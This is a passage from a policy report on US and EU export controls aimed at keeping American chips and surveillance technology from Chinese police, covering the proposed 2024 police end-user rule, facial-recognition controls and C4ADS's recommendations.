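The rule lasted about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) attributes the suspension to trade negotiations with China. In November 2026 the government extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

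The list has also stopped growing. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 organisations in four rounds in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. A control on named buyers needs constant updating because companies rename themselves and new suppliers appear, and this one now depends partly on the trade talks.

### The police rule that BIS proposed in 2024

In July 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have covered police as a class instead of naming each bureau. Exporters would have needed a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

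The proposed definition covered bodies with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from the national ministry down to the city police. It also covered others that do this work for them, which may include data centres, prisons, labour camps and "reeducation facilities". It excluded fire, ambulance and rescue services. The existing rule on military end users covers national police, but it is unclear whether it covers city bureaus and private contractors. The new definition would have settled that. BIS would have decided applications case by case, presuming denial where it saw an unacceptable risk of human-rights abuses.

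Because the T4 is on the Commerce Control List, the rule would have applied to it.

| Buyer of a T4 | October 2019 listing | Rule proposed in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urumqi police | licence needed | licence needed |
| Police in Chengmai County | no licence | licence needed |
| Yanqi vocational school | not named | unclear: a school, but one that monitors its students for a paramilitary body |
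| Ugandan police | no licence | no licence |
| Israel's Unit 8200 | no licence | no licence |

The last two rows show the limits of using the arms-embargo group, whose membership depends on overall foreign policy. Cambodia, for example, dropped out of the group in February 2026, so the rule would have stopped covering its police.

The other part of the proposal was an item control on facial recognition. It would have required a licence to export face-matching software and systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to most countries other than close allies. BIS left out systems that only check whether someone may unlock a phone, a car or a building. The control would have had little effect in China, where police buy Chinese software, but it would have applied to American companies selling to governments that the chip controls don't cover.

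BIS asked for views on such controls in 2020, and 11 of the 22 comments it received were in favor of controlling buyers and uses rather than lengthening the list of controlled items. Exporters argued that a list would be too broad and soon out of date because the products are widespread and have many uses. They pointed out that carmakers were using face recognition for keyless entry. Evidence from police servers supports this argument for chips, because the chips used for surveillance are the same as the ordinary ones. The argument is weaker for software designed to scan crowds, which has few innocent buyers.

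A companion proposal would have extended the military end-user rule from a specified set of items to everything subject to American export rules, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposed Rule Expands Scope of Military End Uses and Users* (2024).

None of this had become law by late 2026. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda of planned rules listed as withdrawn a proposal to add and remove crime-control items, which may or may not be the one on facial recognition. The firm's summary of the 2026 agenda still included the rule on military and intelligence users, but none on police or facial recognition. It listed a control on equipment for monitoring telecommunications networks as a long-term project, which means the department doesn't expect to act on it within a year.

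In August 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that unfinished rules under a 2022 law left "glaring loopholes" (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies*, 2026). In 2018 Congress banned helping foreign *military* intelligence, and the 2022 law let BIS extend the ban to civilian security services. Until BIS does so, the senators wrote, many countries' intelligence agencies can legally hire consultants and buy surveillance and AI technology in the United States.

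The distinction between goods and help also matters for cloud computing, because BIS generally does not treat renting out computing or storage as an export. Cota, Elkins and colleagues write in *China's Technogenocide*, a student report for the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, that Amazon's cloud business works with Dahua and Hikvision on surveillance products outside China, although both companies are on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover this work, because it concerns large volumes of controlled chips. The 2024 proposal would have allowed BIS to restrict Americans' "support" for police bodies, but only those it had specially marked on the Entity List.

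### The European Union's clause on cyber-surveillance

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military or security uses) includes a control based on use. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for a cyber-surveillance product that is not on the EU's control list if a national authority warns that the buyer may intend it for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

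The clause probably wouldn't cover a T4. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for *covert* surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. Spyware and phone-interception equipment fit that definition, but a general-purpose graphics card doesn't, whoever buys it. The European Commission's 2024 guidance says the clause can cover facial recognition in some circumstances, such as when police use it to analyse stored video, but not ordinary cameras that film public places.

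There is little public record of how governments have used the clause. The regulation requires yearly figures on licence applications for cyber-surveillance items, broken down by product and destination but not by customer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a refusal kept anything from a police force. There is no well-known case of the clause stopping a sale to the Chinese police.

### What C4ADS recommends

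In May 2026, based on its study of data centres in Xinjiang, C4ADS proposed that the Commerce Department put China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries on the Entity List and require checks after shipment on dual-use technology bound for regions with a documented record of atrocities. It also proposed clearer liability for exporters whose hardware reaches users linked to the military or intelligence services.

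China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. The parent company is under US Treasury sanctions, but C4ADS notes that these haven't stopped the subsidiary from serving military and intelligence customers. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS would have to name every provincial subsidiary, as C4ADS suggests.

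Listing China Telecom would also harm ordinary people. It is one of the country's three big phone operators, with hundreds of millions of customers, and a listing would cover spare parts for their network as well as servers for the Corps. BIS could reduce that harm by listing only the Xinjiang subsidiary, though the parent could then buy on its behalf. Either way, the effect on AI would be small, since China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter language model entirely on Chinese chips.

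**Checks after shipment.** American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's permission, which is very unlikely for police buildings in Xinjiang. Requiring inspections there would therefore effectively ban direct sales. C4ADS may want that, but an explicit ban would be simpler to write and cheaper to run.

Indirect sales are harder to control. A gaming card goes from the factory to a distributor, so its papers don't name a police buyer. If Chinese customers bought five million such cards a year and 10,000 ended up with the police, an inspector tracing cards at random would have to follow 500, on average, to find one. BIS doesn't have the staff for that. For the 2026 fiscal year, BIS (2025) requested $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 figure. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement, according to Miller & Chevalier, and has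 asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Most of that effort will surely go to smuggled H200s, where one case can involve hundreds of millions of dollars.

Tracing suppliers through public tenders would cost much less. With a handful of researchers, IPVM and C4ADS find police contracts that name American parts and often the winning bidder. BIS could ask manufacturers to stop supplying the dealers behind those bidders. But police could respond by omitting model numbers from their tenders, and outsiders would lose one of their best sources on Chinese surveillance.

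Exporters already risk large penalties for ignoring warning signs. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures over sales to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. BIS argued that the company had "reason to know" who its customer was. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the sales at issue and the most the law allows. Both cases concerned the chip industry rather than the police.

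The effect of clearer liability would depend on what it required of exporters. Nvidia could reasonably bar its distributors from selling to police, audit the largest ones and cut off any that appear in police tenders. But if it were liable for every card that reached a police server, whether or not it could have known, its only safe course would be to stop selling cheap cards in China, and gamers, universities and small businesses would lose them. C4ADS's wording refers only to military and intelligence users, which probably includes the Corps but not a county police bureau in Hainan.

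### How much a buyer rule could achieve

A rule on police buyers burdens other people less than a lower chip threshold does. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to generate fewer than 200 licence applications, each taking about half an hour, for a total of under 100 hours. It would not have affected gamers. But so few applications also suggest that such a rule would cover few sales. If fewer than 200 exporters expect to sell knowingly to police in more than 20 countries, most of the hardware must reach the police through dealers.

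Police could also switch to Chinese chips. Huawei's Atlas 300I Pro, an inference card, does 140 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 1,120, slightly more than the T4's, and it has 24 gigabytes of memory compared with the T4's 16. Eight of these cards could do the Chengmai server's work once Hikvision had adapted its software. The adaptation would take engineers some months, but Hikvision is a large company and would need to do it only once. A buyer rule on cheap chips would therefore probably delay some projects and make them slightly more expensive, but would rarely prevent one.

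A rule on police buyers might achieve more with the older American products that Chinese police still depend on. Kang found that contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft systems remain "ubiquitous" in Chinese policing, often through third parties. Police in Xinjiang built their detention lists on databases like these, and engineers there considered the foreign software irreplaceable. A chip threshold doesn't affect such systems, but the rule could cover the spare parts and software updates that keep them running. This opportunity is shrinking because Chinese companies have already replaced some of the American products and have time to replace more with each year of delay.
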